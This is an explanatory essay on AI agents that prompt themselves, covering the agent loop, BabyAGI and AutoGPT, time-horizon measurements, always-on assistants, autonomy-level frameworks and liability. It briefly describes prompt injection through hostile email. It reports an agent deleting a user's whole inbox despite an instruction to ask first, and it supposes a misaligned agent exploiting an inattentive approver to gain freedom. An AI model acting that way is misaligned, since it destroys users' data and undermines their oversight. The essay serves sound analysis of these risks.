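# AI systems that set their own prompts and tasks: autonomy, risk and the human creative role

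## How AI systems came to write their own prompts

Self-prompting means that an AI system writes the text that starts or directs its own next step. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly everything a chatbot did began with a sentence someone had just typed. Four years later, a $20-a-month subscription buys an assistant that reads the subscriber's mail in the background, chooses something in it to work on and notifies them when there is something to look at. People disagree about whether companies should pursue this kind of autonomy, limit it or refuse to build it. They also disagree about whether skilled people, especially creative people, will keep a role once machines set tasks as well as carry them out. Both arguments depend on which text a person wrote and which the system wrote, and this is harder to determine from a running system than one might expect.

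### The agent loop

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it one word or piece of a word at a time. In everyday use, "prompt" means the question a user typed, but that question may be only a small part of the text the model receives, which also contains the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, documents and search results. The model processes all of this text in the same way, whoever or whatever wrote it. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it can draw only on its training and the current prompt.

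The ordinary software around the model is the harness. It assembles the prompt, sends it off and deals with what comes back. For a plain chatbot that means displaying the answer and waiting. An agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop, with tools and memory, so that it can act and see the results:

1. The harness builds a prompt from the goal, any stored notes and the latest results.
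2. The model produces some reasoning and a request for an action, such as a web search or a command to run.
3. The harness carries out the action and adds both the model's text and the result to the prompt.
4. The harness calls the model again, and keeps doing so until the output declares the work finished or a limit on time or money runs out.

From the second pass onwards, part of the prompt is the model's own writing. If the first output contained the words "next, find the lease", those words shape the next output just as they would if a person had typed them. Mechanically, this is all that self-prompting involves. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent as a model that reasons and plans, with a memory and external tools. Some groups call the software that connects these parts a "scaffold", and others call it a "harness".

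A chatbot helps to draft an email, whereas an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it, as Ortutay (2026) explained in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*.

### BabyAGI and AutoGPT

Two hobby projects made the loop famous in the spring of 2023, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. The investor Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, a short Python script, and the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a larger program. Chen and colleagues write that both "iteratively generate goals, solve subtasks, and prompt themselves to take new actions".

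BabyAGI needed two pieces of text from its user, an objective and a first task. The sample objective in the original script was to solve world hunger, and the sample first task was to develop a task list. From there the harness cycled through a handful of model calls:

1. Create a task list. The model answers the first task by writing out things to do.
2. Rank it. A prompt containing the objective and the unfinished tasks asks the model to put them in order.
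3. Execute the top task. The harness sends that task to the model together with the objective and the stored results of related earlier tasks, then files the answer in a database.
4. Add new tasks. Another prompt shows the model the latest result and asks what further tasks it suggests, and the harness returns to the ranking step.

Nakajima wrote the templates for these prompts, the user wrote the objective, and the model wrote nearly everything else, including the tasks it then performed. AutoGPT had no separate ranking step. Its user gave the agent a name, a role and a few goals. At each turn, the model produced a thought, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command from a fixed menu. By default, the program waited for the user to approve each command, but a "continuous mode" turned this off.

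Neither did much useful work. They strayed from their tasks, repeated themselves and ran up bills, partly because errors accumulate over many steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman (2026) interviewed for *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, said that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If the errors are independent and nothing catches them, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

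Many of the problems in 2023 came from errors that nothing caught. The first version of BabyAGI had no tools, so when a task was to "research" a subject, the model simply wrote a paragraph about it, and the next prompt presented that paragraph as a finding. The script saved any mistakes to its database and generated new tasks from them. It also kept prompting the model for more tasks, whether or not the objective required any, and had no test for whether the work was finished.

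### What has changed since

The models got much better at long tasks. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

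GPT-4, the best model available to AutoGPT's first users, has a time horizon of about four minutes, or 37 seconds at 80% reliability. An overnight run on such a model had almost no chance of succeeding, whatever the harness did. By March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

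A 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can be left alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

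The trend seems more reliable than the individual time horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times, about as large as the spread between people, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

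METR's tasks may not resemble real jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's for the same models. Naam reconstructed those estimates from a general index of benchmark scores, so the exact ratios deserve some caution. The direction of the gap is still believable, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark the answers. Work such as managing an inbox is messier, and METR itself found that agents do worse on messier work.

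Models' judgment also lags. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one exercise in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. This is only one small test, but it involved setting a worthwhile task, which BabyAGI was bad at.

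The change came partly from better models. Developers now train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on coding and mathematics problems that software can check, including some that models invent. Harnesses also give agents a real computer, a browser and files that persist between sessions, so a wrong step often produces an error message that the model can respond to. Most current agents no longer use separate prompts to list and rank tasks. They usually write a to-do list as they work and revise it as results come in.

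### Four cases that share one loop

People use "self-prompting", "autonomous" or "proactive" to describe four situations that should be distinguished. All four use the same loop, but they differ in what a person supplied before it started.

Most agents divide an assigned goal into steps. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that he had asked an agent to get some clothes picked up for dry-cleaning. The agent chose every step itself. It emailed the cleaner, agreed on a time, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and then notified Greenstein.

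*Continuing after each stop* means prompting the model again without waiting for a person. A model's output will eventually state that the job is finished or end with a question, and a chatbot's harness would then wait for a reply. Some harnesses instead send another prompt, which may repeat the original instruction or just tell the model to carry on. AutoGPT's continuous mode removed a similar pause before each command. A person still assigns the goal in these systems, but there is no longer a pause in which somebody would have looked at the work.

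An agent can also *start work unasked under a standing instruction*. The user says once what to look after, and weeks later the system sets itself a task that no person specified, in pursuit of the user's aim. This is what makers of consumer assistants mostly mean by "proactive".

Finally, a system might *choose a goal with none given*. This possibility alarms or excites people most, but it is much rarer than the marketing suggests. Sabrina Ortiz, a technology reporter and self-described sceptic about agents, switched on OpenAI's assistant, Dots, typed nothing further and began to receive notices about things it had flagged. She called the results amazing (*Dots opens up*, 2026). OpenAI built Dots to look for ways to help, so it was following the company's standing instruction, even though it can look as though it found its own purpose. A clean example of goal choice is hard to set up, since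 even "do whatever you like" is a prompt that a person wrote.

The cases can be hard to tell apart. An agent told "tell me if my internet bill goes up" has little to decide, whereas one told "help my business grow" has nearly everything to decide and may end up with tasks its owner would never have thought of. Autonomy scales grade systems by how far they act without a person's involvement, which is different from how far they choose their own tasks, since an agent can have a narrow assigned goal and no supervision.

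### A worked example

Suppose someone who is moving house has an always-on assistant. A timer in the harness wakes it at seven each morning. The table lists, in order, the main pieces of text that pass through the model on one morning.

| Text | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| "Ask for approval before sending mail or spending money." | A person: an employee of the developer |
| "Keep an eye on my mail and sort out anything to do with the move." | A person: the user, three weeks ago |
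| "Scheduled wake-up. Read your notes, then check for new mail." | A person: a programmer wrote the wording, and the timer sends it |
| "We can't do the 14th any more. Would the 16th suit you?" | A person: someone at the removal firm |
| "Task: check whether the 16th is free and draft a reply." | The system |
| "16th: dentist, 3 p.m." | A person: the user, in a calendar that the system has just opened |
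| "The 16th works if you can finish by 2.30." | The system, as a draft awaiting approval |
| "Movers now proposed for the 16th. Tomorrow: check that the keys will be ready by then." | The system, as a note in its memory |

The user did nothing that morning, and their only instruction is three weeks old. The system wrote the task, then the reply, then the note. The next day's wake-up will put that note into the prompt, and the assistant will then start following up on keys that no person has mentioned. After a month of such mornings, the assistant may have written almost all of the notes that steer it.

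People other than users and developers can also add text to an assistant's prompt. The removal firm's email, for example, arrives in the same string of text as the instructions. A hostile sender can exploit this by writing an email that reads like an order to the assistant, an attack known as prompt injection.

### The assistants of 2026

The current product closest to this example is OpenClaw, an open-source harness that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in late 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes messages through ordinary chat apps and works with models from several companies. In the version that became popular in early 2026, a timer called a heartbeat fired every half hour by default and sent the model a stock prompt telling it to read a checklist file, act on it, and return a set phrase if nothing needed doing. The agent can also add entries to its own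 schedule, which sets when its next prompt arrives and some of what that prompt contains.

OpenAI announced Dots at its developer conference in September 2026, at first for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it extended them to the $20 tier and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is shut. It can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Nearly all the examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are standing-instruction cases. In one, the Dot finds that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

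Always-on work uses a great deal of computing power, so the launch was limited. OpenAI has since begun routing tasks to cheaper models. According to Forlini, the company says that one of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much on the more challenging everyday tasks as GPT-6 Astra, its top model when Dots launched.

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. In Meta's description, which Ortutay quotes, a person shares a goal, and Muse helps to make a plan and "then advances the work on its own". The user still assigns the goal, though it can be as loose as starting a business. Like a Dot, Muse works on a separate virtual machine. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes a second agent, Sentinel, which checks that Muse does nothing online that the user has not approved.

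### How much attention they need

The best-known OpenClaw story is an accident involving Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She had tried out an email workflow on a test inbox for weeks, but in her real inbox the agent deleted everything, despite an instruction to stop and ask first. In a post that Goldman reported in February 2026, Yue described racing to the computer to stop it "like I was defusing a bomb". She said the agent had lost her original instruction. This failure is unsurprising given how the loop works, because an instruction affects the agent only while the harness keeps it in the prompt.

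The other people Goldman spoke to described the more tedious burden of reading logs, checking outputs and stepping in before something went wrong. Despite the success with the dry-cleaning, Greenstein still compared the technology to "a toddler that needs to be overseen". Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, said that most agents in companies need a babysitter. Breeanna Whitehead, who builds such systems for executives, thought the skill lay in deciding beforehand which jobs to hand over completely, which to review quickly and which to keep. By contrast, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote of waking up to find that an agent had done eight hours of work overnight.

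Those accounts are ten months old, and at METR's doubling rate, horizons have grown roughly sevenfold since. Reviews of Dots are more favourable. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer had one that turned down a radio request because it clashed with his schedule. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's form by finding the lease and searching city websites and budget documents. Newton called Dots highly capable after this test, which Newsroom America summarises in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) reports getting an unrequested warning that a new flight would clash with a meeting request still unread in Slack.

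Shipper nonetheless advised most readers to wait. Messages went missing, permissions kept failing, and at times neither the user nor the Dot could identify which of several computers and chat threads to work in. These are mostly faults of the harness, and a longer time horizon does not fix them. OpenAI's December update added a screen where users can watch, stop or redirect their Dots' background work, so the company evidently expects people to keep checking it. How much time they spend checking is unknown. All of these reports come from enthusiasts, consultants and journalists, some after only a few days' use, and none of them compared the time spent on supervision with the time saved.

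## The view that autonomy should be granted by levels

AutoGPT's continuous mode let a weak model run without asking its user anything, while many current agents are far more capable but still ask before spending ten dollars. Many researchers, engineers and policy analysts want to treat what a system can do separately from what people let it do alone. They see autonomy as a setting that someone should choose for each kind of work, raise when there is evidence that the safeguards hold, and lower when the safeguards fail.

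In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out a version of this view that several later frameworks have borrowed. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish this from "agency", which depends on what the agent's tools let it do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it works through sums in the background unsupervised. An agent with a browser and access to every file can still have low autonomy if it must consult its user at each turn.

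### Why keep permission apart from capability

A new employee may be able to negotiate a contract but still need a manager's approval to sign it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents at ExxonMobil, where they work. Reviewers rate a system's capability from C1 to C5, and this rating caps its permitted level of autonomy, which runs from A1 to A5. They then lower the permitted level until they judge the risk acceptable.

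At A1 the agent performs a single task when a person calls it, at A2 it gives advice, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 people set goals and limits but no longer watch the steps, and at A5 they set only policies. If even A1 looks too risky, the project goes back for redesign. ExxonMobil runs one data-engineering agent below the level its capabilities would allow. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

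The harm an agent can do depends on the action as well as on the agent's skill. A team can undo a coding agent's changes using the project's history, but nobody can undo a bad command to a chemical plant. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that approving an action does not change whether it can be undone. If a user approves the deletion of an inbox, the mail is still lost. A low autonomy level therefore works best when the agent's tools are also restricted.

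Time horizons now double every few months, so if permissions rose automatically with capability, each new model would gain authority that nobody had decided to give it. If permissions are set separately, an organisation can install the stronger model, keep the old permissions and extend them after reviewing some months of logs.

An autonomy level also need not apply to a whole product. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels for medical software and assign one to each pairing of a task with an action. The same system might send appointment reminders by itself but need a clinician's authorisation for every drug order. They treat greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital may reasonably limit a system to giving advice permanently. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, advises software engineers to set the level no higher than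 the available verification can justify.

### Older scales

The idea is much older than language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, published a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it in time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether it tells the human afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the human. The permission prompt, in which an agent asks a person to approve one action before taking it, is level 5 on this scale.

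Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scheme in 2000 by splitting the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Each function could have its own level of automation. An air traffic system might collect and sort radar data automatically while leaving every decision to the controller. They advised designers to choose levels first by their effects on the operator, including workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of mistakes.

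The best-known scale is the set of levels for driving automation that the engineering body SAE has published since 2014. It runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives everywhere, in all conditions). At level 2 the driver must stay engaged, at level 3 the driver must be ready to take over, and at level 4 the car needs no driver under specified conditions. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. Several AI scales copy this one, including the scale for database agents in *Data Agents* (2026). But SAE's definition of the driving task explicitly excludes choosing the destination, so its scale is an awkward model for assistants that choose their own tasks.

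OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023), by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, lists seven practices instead of levels. Developers and users should check that an agent suits the task, limit its actions and require approval for some of them, give it cautious defaults, make its activity readable, monitor it automatically, make it traceable to someone responsible, and keep the ability to stop it. Nearly all of these reappear as controls in the later scales.

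### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role. To show that the level can be chosen freely, they keep the model, the tools and the request the same at every level. In the request, a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

1. Operator. The user plans the research and does it, calling on the agent to summarise a report or complete a line of code. The agent may offer help unasked, but it does nothing until the user agrees. It can still overstep by making a judgement that belongs to the user, such as which data sources are more reliable.
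2. Collaborator. The user and the agent draw up a plan and work in parallel. The user can edit anything and take over the agent's part at any time. Trouble comes from the division of labour, when the user hands over a job that the agent does badly or fails to notice that it is inventing references.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over. The agent may ask at the wrong moment, and one late correction can force it to redo much of the work.
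4. Approver. The user decides in advance which actions need approval and afterwards hears only about those and about obstacles, such as a missing password. Users may approve without reading. An agent may also fail to recognise that an action is consequential, and a misaligned one, pursuing aims that nobody wanted, could exploit an inattentive user to gain more freedom.
5. Observer. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, and nothing else. Small errors compound with nobody to correct them.

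Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for sealed environments and for material so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build systems at the top level of their own scale.

By the end of 2025, products already existed at all five levels. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used public documentation to apply the levels to 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, people configured agents at levels 1 and 2, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. A single product could also span most of the scale. ChatGPT Agent ranged from answering questions to acting on websites,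 so its users might not have realised which requests would have consequences outside the chat.

### One assistant on two scales

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classifies agent platforms partly by how much authority the user hands over. At level 2, the agent proposes actions and a person approves each one. At level 4, it carries out complex goals from start to finish. OpenClaw is designed to work at level 2, but many users choose the "allow always" option in its permission prompts, which in effect makes it a level 4 agent.

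Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) reach a different answer in *Agents of Chaos*, using a scale from 0 to 5 by their co-author, the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky. They ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks with no restrictions on tools, and let them rewrite even their own operating instructions. Li and colleagues' definitions would put such agents at about level 4. Shapira and colleagues put them at level 2 of Mirsky's scale, because level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a task exceeds its competence and hand it to a person, which these agents could not do reliably.

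An agent can rise on one scale and fall on the other, because Mirsky's measures competence and Li and colleagues' measures permission. If a new version of OpenClaw learned to stop and consult its owner at the right moments, it would rise on Mirsky's scale, but it might fall on Li and colleagues' because a person was approving more of its actions. Neither scale measures how much independence an agent actually exercises. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents hardly ever used their scheduled wake-ups to pursue a goal, and usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this.

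Autonomy is commonly confused with capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. It also notes that an influential scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind ties higher autonomy to progress in capability. Feng and colleagues wanted to separate the two.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate an agent on four properties instead of giving it a single number: autonomy, efficacy (how much it can change, and in what kind of environment), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get 3 out of 5 for autonomy. On efficacy, AlphaGo gets 1, because it can affect only a simulated game, while Claude gets 3. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would treat the two systems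 alike. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also say that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless the system is wholly contained, robustly aligned and significantly limited in its capabilities.

### Who chooses the task

A person can approve every action an agent takes without helping to decide what it works on. When a Dot proposes a refund on a television, for example, it has chosen the task and the user approves the action. This could be level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, since the user's only role seems to be approval. It also resembles level 1, where an agent may suggest ways to help and then wait.

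The difficulty comes from their definition of a user as whoever issues the initial request, since nobody requested this refund. The user can also be another AI system, so an agent could qualify for level 1, with its "operator" in charge at every step, while no human was involved.

Other frameworks include the choice of task, but usually combine it with something else. The scale in Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on legal liability, combines who decides when the agent acts with other factors into one overall level. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates them most clearly, classifying each act by whether an instruction prompted it and, separately, by whether it was permitted. Work that arises later under a standing commitment counts as self-initiated, even though a person made the original arrangement.

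| Framework | What it rates | How it treats the choice of task |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Leaves it out: every level starts from a request |
| Li and colleagues | Authority handed to the agent | Leaves it out: agents pursue goals that users specify |
| Zheng and colleagues | Permission, capped by capability | People set goals at A4 and only policies at A5 |
| *Data Agents* | Independence from people | Explicit instructions and supervision both end at level 4 |
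| Interface | Control, scope and access | Asks who decides when to act, then merges the answer into one level |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Four separate properties | Puts generating its own goals at the top of goal complexity |
| *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* | Each act, with no levels | Records it separately from permission |

An agent can choose its own tasks before it is very capable and while people supervise it, though most of these schemes assume otherwise. BabyAGI invented tasks in 2023 and was bad at nearly everything, and a Dot invents tasks but asks permission for the consequential steps. An autonomy level still helps decide which actions need approval, but a buyer or regulator should ask separately where the agent's tasks come from.

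### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The certifier could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that it behaves at, say, level 3 and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and agents could read. A certificate would cover one set of technical specifications in one operating environment, so giving the agent a new tool would require a renewal.

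In the suggested test, the certifier picks a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. An agent that reaches the mark is level 5. If it falls short, a person gives it the kind of help typical of level 4, then level 3, and so on until it passes. The agent's level therefore depends on the least help it needs to pass.

This makes the level depend on capability again. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and an agent designed to consult its user scores 85% without help. The test would rate it level 5, although its design belongs at level 3. A weak agent that never consults anyone could be rated level 1. To certify that an agent goes no higher than level 3, the tests would have to show that it still consults the user when it could finish alone.

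Self-prompting is also a problem for certificates, because Feng and colleagues count prompts among the specifications that a certificate covers. OpenClaw agents can rewrite their instruction files, and most always-on assistants add notes to their own prompts, so a certificate would lapse within a day if read strictly. A workable certificate would have to cover limits that the agent cannot edit, such as a payment system that blocks any purchase the user hasn't confirmed.

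### Who pays when something goes wrong

Levels might also help courts in negligence cases, where an injured person must usually show that someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. This is hard to show when several companies built the agent, its user gave it a vague goal, and nobody predicted what it would do.

Interface models its approach to liability on British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and the company behind the system is responsible instead. In civil cases, insurers compensate victims promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. For agents, liability would similarly depend on who has control. Users would bear most of it at low levels of autonomy and developers at level 5, where strict liability might apply, so that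 a developer would pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. The brief's summary starts the shift towards developers at level 3, but its main text starts it at level 4.

Assigning liability by level is harder when users can change the level themselves, as they can with OpenClaw's "allow always" option. A user who chooses it moves the agent from level 2 to level 4 and, on a simple reading, would also move the liability to the developer. Interface recognises a version of this danger and wants users to keep a duty of care when they decide to deploy an agent. That is sensible, but a court would then have to consider who raised the level as well as the level itself. The comparison with cars is also incomplete, because British law requires a self-driving car to be authorised before it goes on the road, and Interface found no comparable regime for agents.

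### Whether competition pushes every product upwards

All these schemes assume that somebody will limit the agents' autonomy, but competition may discourage companies from doing so. Permission prompts are tedious, so if one company's assistant asks ten times a day and a rival's asks once, users may switch. The cautious company then has to ask less often or lose its market. Forlini presented the wider release of Dots as part of OpenAI's competition with Meta's Muse. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses and that OpenAI is working on help in live meetings, additions that give the agents more to do.

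Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest reply in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society only as fast as organisations could reorganise around them. They distinguish capability from power and argue that people and institutions decide what a system may control, however capable it becomes. In their view, control requires neither a perfectly aligned model nor a person reading every output. Engineers already have audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when readings look wrong, and the rule of giving each component only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control.

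On competition, they argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where Uber and Cruise gave up their programmes after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. The example is persuasive for products whose failures are public and expensive for the company, but less so when a user can grant wide powers with one click and a mistake harms a stranger, such as someone whose private email an assistant forwards.

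Li and colleagues report figures from spring 2026 that fit both sides. OpenClaw was adopted quickly, with more than three million monthly users within about five months of its release, but no Fortune 500 company was a customer. LangGraph, a toolkit that they rate at levels 2 to 3, had far fewer stars on the code-sharing site GitHub but was in use at about 400 companies, including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. LangGraph also has better security and is meant for programmers, so its lower autonomy may not be why companies chose it. Still, large firms were evidently in no hurry to buy the most autonomous product.

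Liability rules could strengthen that preference. Interface argues that if the law held level 5 agents to a higher standard, developers would have a reason to sell level 3 or 4 agents with built-in approval steps. Critics respond that such rules would burden small firms most, and there is little evidence either way.

In consumer software the objection looks largely right. Staufer and colleagues found two browser agents, one of them Perplexity's Comet, that gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun. The approvals that remain are mostly for payments, logins and similar steps. Keverenge reports, for example, that US subscribers approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. A company that wants to keep more approvals than its rivals needs a rule that binds them too. Finance may get such a rule. The Express Tribune reports in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight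 of agentic AI* (2026) that an international watchdog wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human.

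## The view that AI systems should set their own tasks

Most autonomy scales leave the choice of tasks to people, but some AI researchers want AI systems to make that choice. They are thinking mainly of training, where they think a system that practises only tasks set by people will stop improving once it becomes more capable than those people. Companies that sell assistants also want systems to choose tasks, because users often don't know what to ask for.

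### When human teaching runs out

Language models learn first by imitating human text, and then from people who write model answers or rate the model's own. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that this alone is unlikely to take AI beyond human ability in many important fields. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. The argument goes like this:

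1. Developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. Writing new tasks by hand is slow and expensive, as Clune pointed out in *AI-GAs* (2019), because each task has to suit what the learner can do at the time.
2. A system abler than people would gain little from imitating them. If experts also rate its answers, training will discourage any good strategy that the experts fail to appreciate.
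3. A fixed stock of machine-written exercises doesn't solve the problem, since a learner that keeps improving soon outgrows it.
4. The learner therefore needs data that gets harder as it gets better. Its own attempts, together with their results, can provide that.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by trial and error. Software checked each attempt, so the proofs didn't need human review.

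They expect future agents to learn this way over months or years, from the measured consequences of their actions. For example, an expert who scores a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging the result. If someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted, that report is experience, and an agent could learn from it that the expert was wrong.

The user still sets the aim. A user might ask an agent to "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent would learn to raise that reward, while the user's satisfaction would gradually adjust which measurements counted. So the argument shows at most that a strong system needs its own experience, not that it needs its own goals. Even AlphaProof practised largely on problems that people had written and another model had translated into formal language.

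Developers have used reinforcement learning more since 2023 and made fast progress with it, which fits Silver and Sutton's forecast. But the progress is clearest where software can check the answer. For other work, Silver and Sutton suggest signals such as sales, exam results and "likes", which are easy to count but often poor measures of what people want. Investors seem convinced by the forecast. *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round of around a billion dollars.

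### Algorithms that invent the tasks

Jeff Clune, who was then at Uber AI Labs, wanted machines to choose the tasks as well. He proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn how to produce general AI so that engineers didn't have to assemble it part by part. Such an algorithm would have to learn good network designs, learning methods and training environments. Clune thought the environments would be the hardest part. His evidence that the approach can work is biological evolution, which produced intelligence without being directed toward it. Each new organism created opportunities for others, as gazelles did for cheetahs, and this process eventually produced human minds. It also took an enormous amount of computation, which Clune hoped to reduce by copying only the essentials.

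A small version already existed. In POET, which Clune and his colleagues published in 2019, simulated robots learn to cross obstacle courses that the program itself designs:

1. A robot trains on an easy course until it does well enough.
2. The program copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap.
3. It tries the existing robots on the new course, and discards the course if it is too easy or too hard for them.
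4. It puts a copy of the best robot on the new course to train, while the others carry on with theirs.

Robots also move between courses, and sometimes a robot from another course succeeds where the original one was stuck. But POET can vary only the hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it can never set a task involving a door. Self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself, has the same limit, since a program can't learn to drive by playing Go.

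Clune thought AI-generating algorithms were slightly more likely than the part-by-part route to reach general AI first, though he was very unsure. The strongest systems since then have started from human text, which gave them knowledge that an AI-generating algorithm would have had to develop. This weakens the case for starting from nothing more than the case for invented tasks, because a language model can write tasks in words or code. In Absolute Zero (2025), for example, one model both sets and attempts coding problems.

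### Why a fixed target can get in the way

In 2007 the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley was using Picbreeder, a website he had built with his students. It displayed 15 variations on an image and bred new ones from those the user liked. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019) describes how an alien that Stanley was breeding turned into a race car, which he had not been trying to make.

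Stanley and Lehman argued from such cases in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that the steps leading to an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal, so anyone who rewards only visible progress towards it will discard them. Clune gives the example of the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. Rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year would not have produced it.

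Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea on simulated robots in a maze. Ordinary evolutionary search keeps the robots that finish nearest the exit, and many of those are in dead ends. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and scores each robot by how unusual its finishing point is:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

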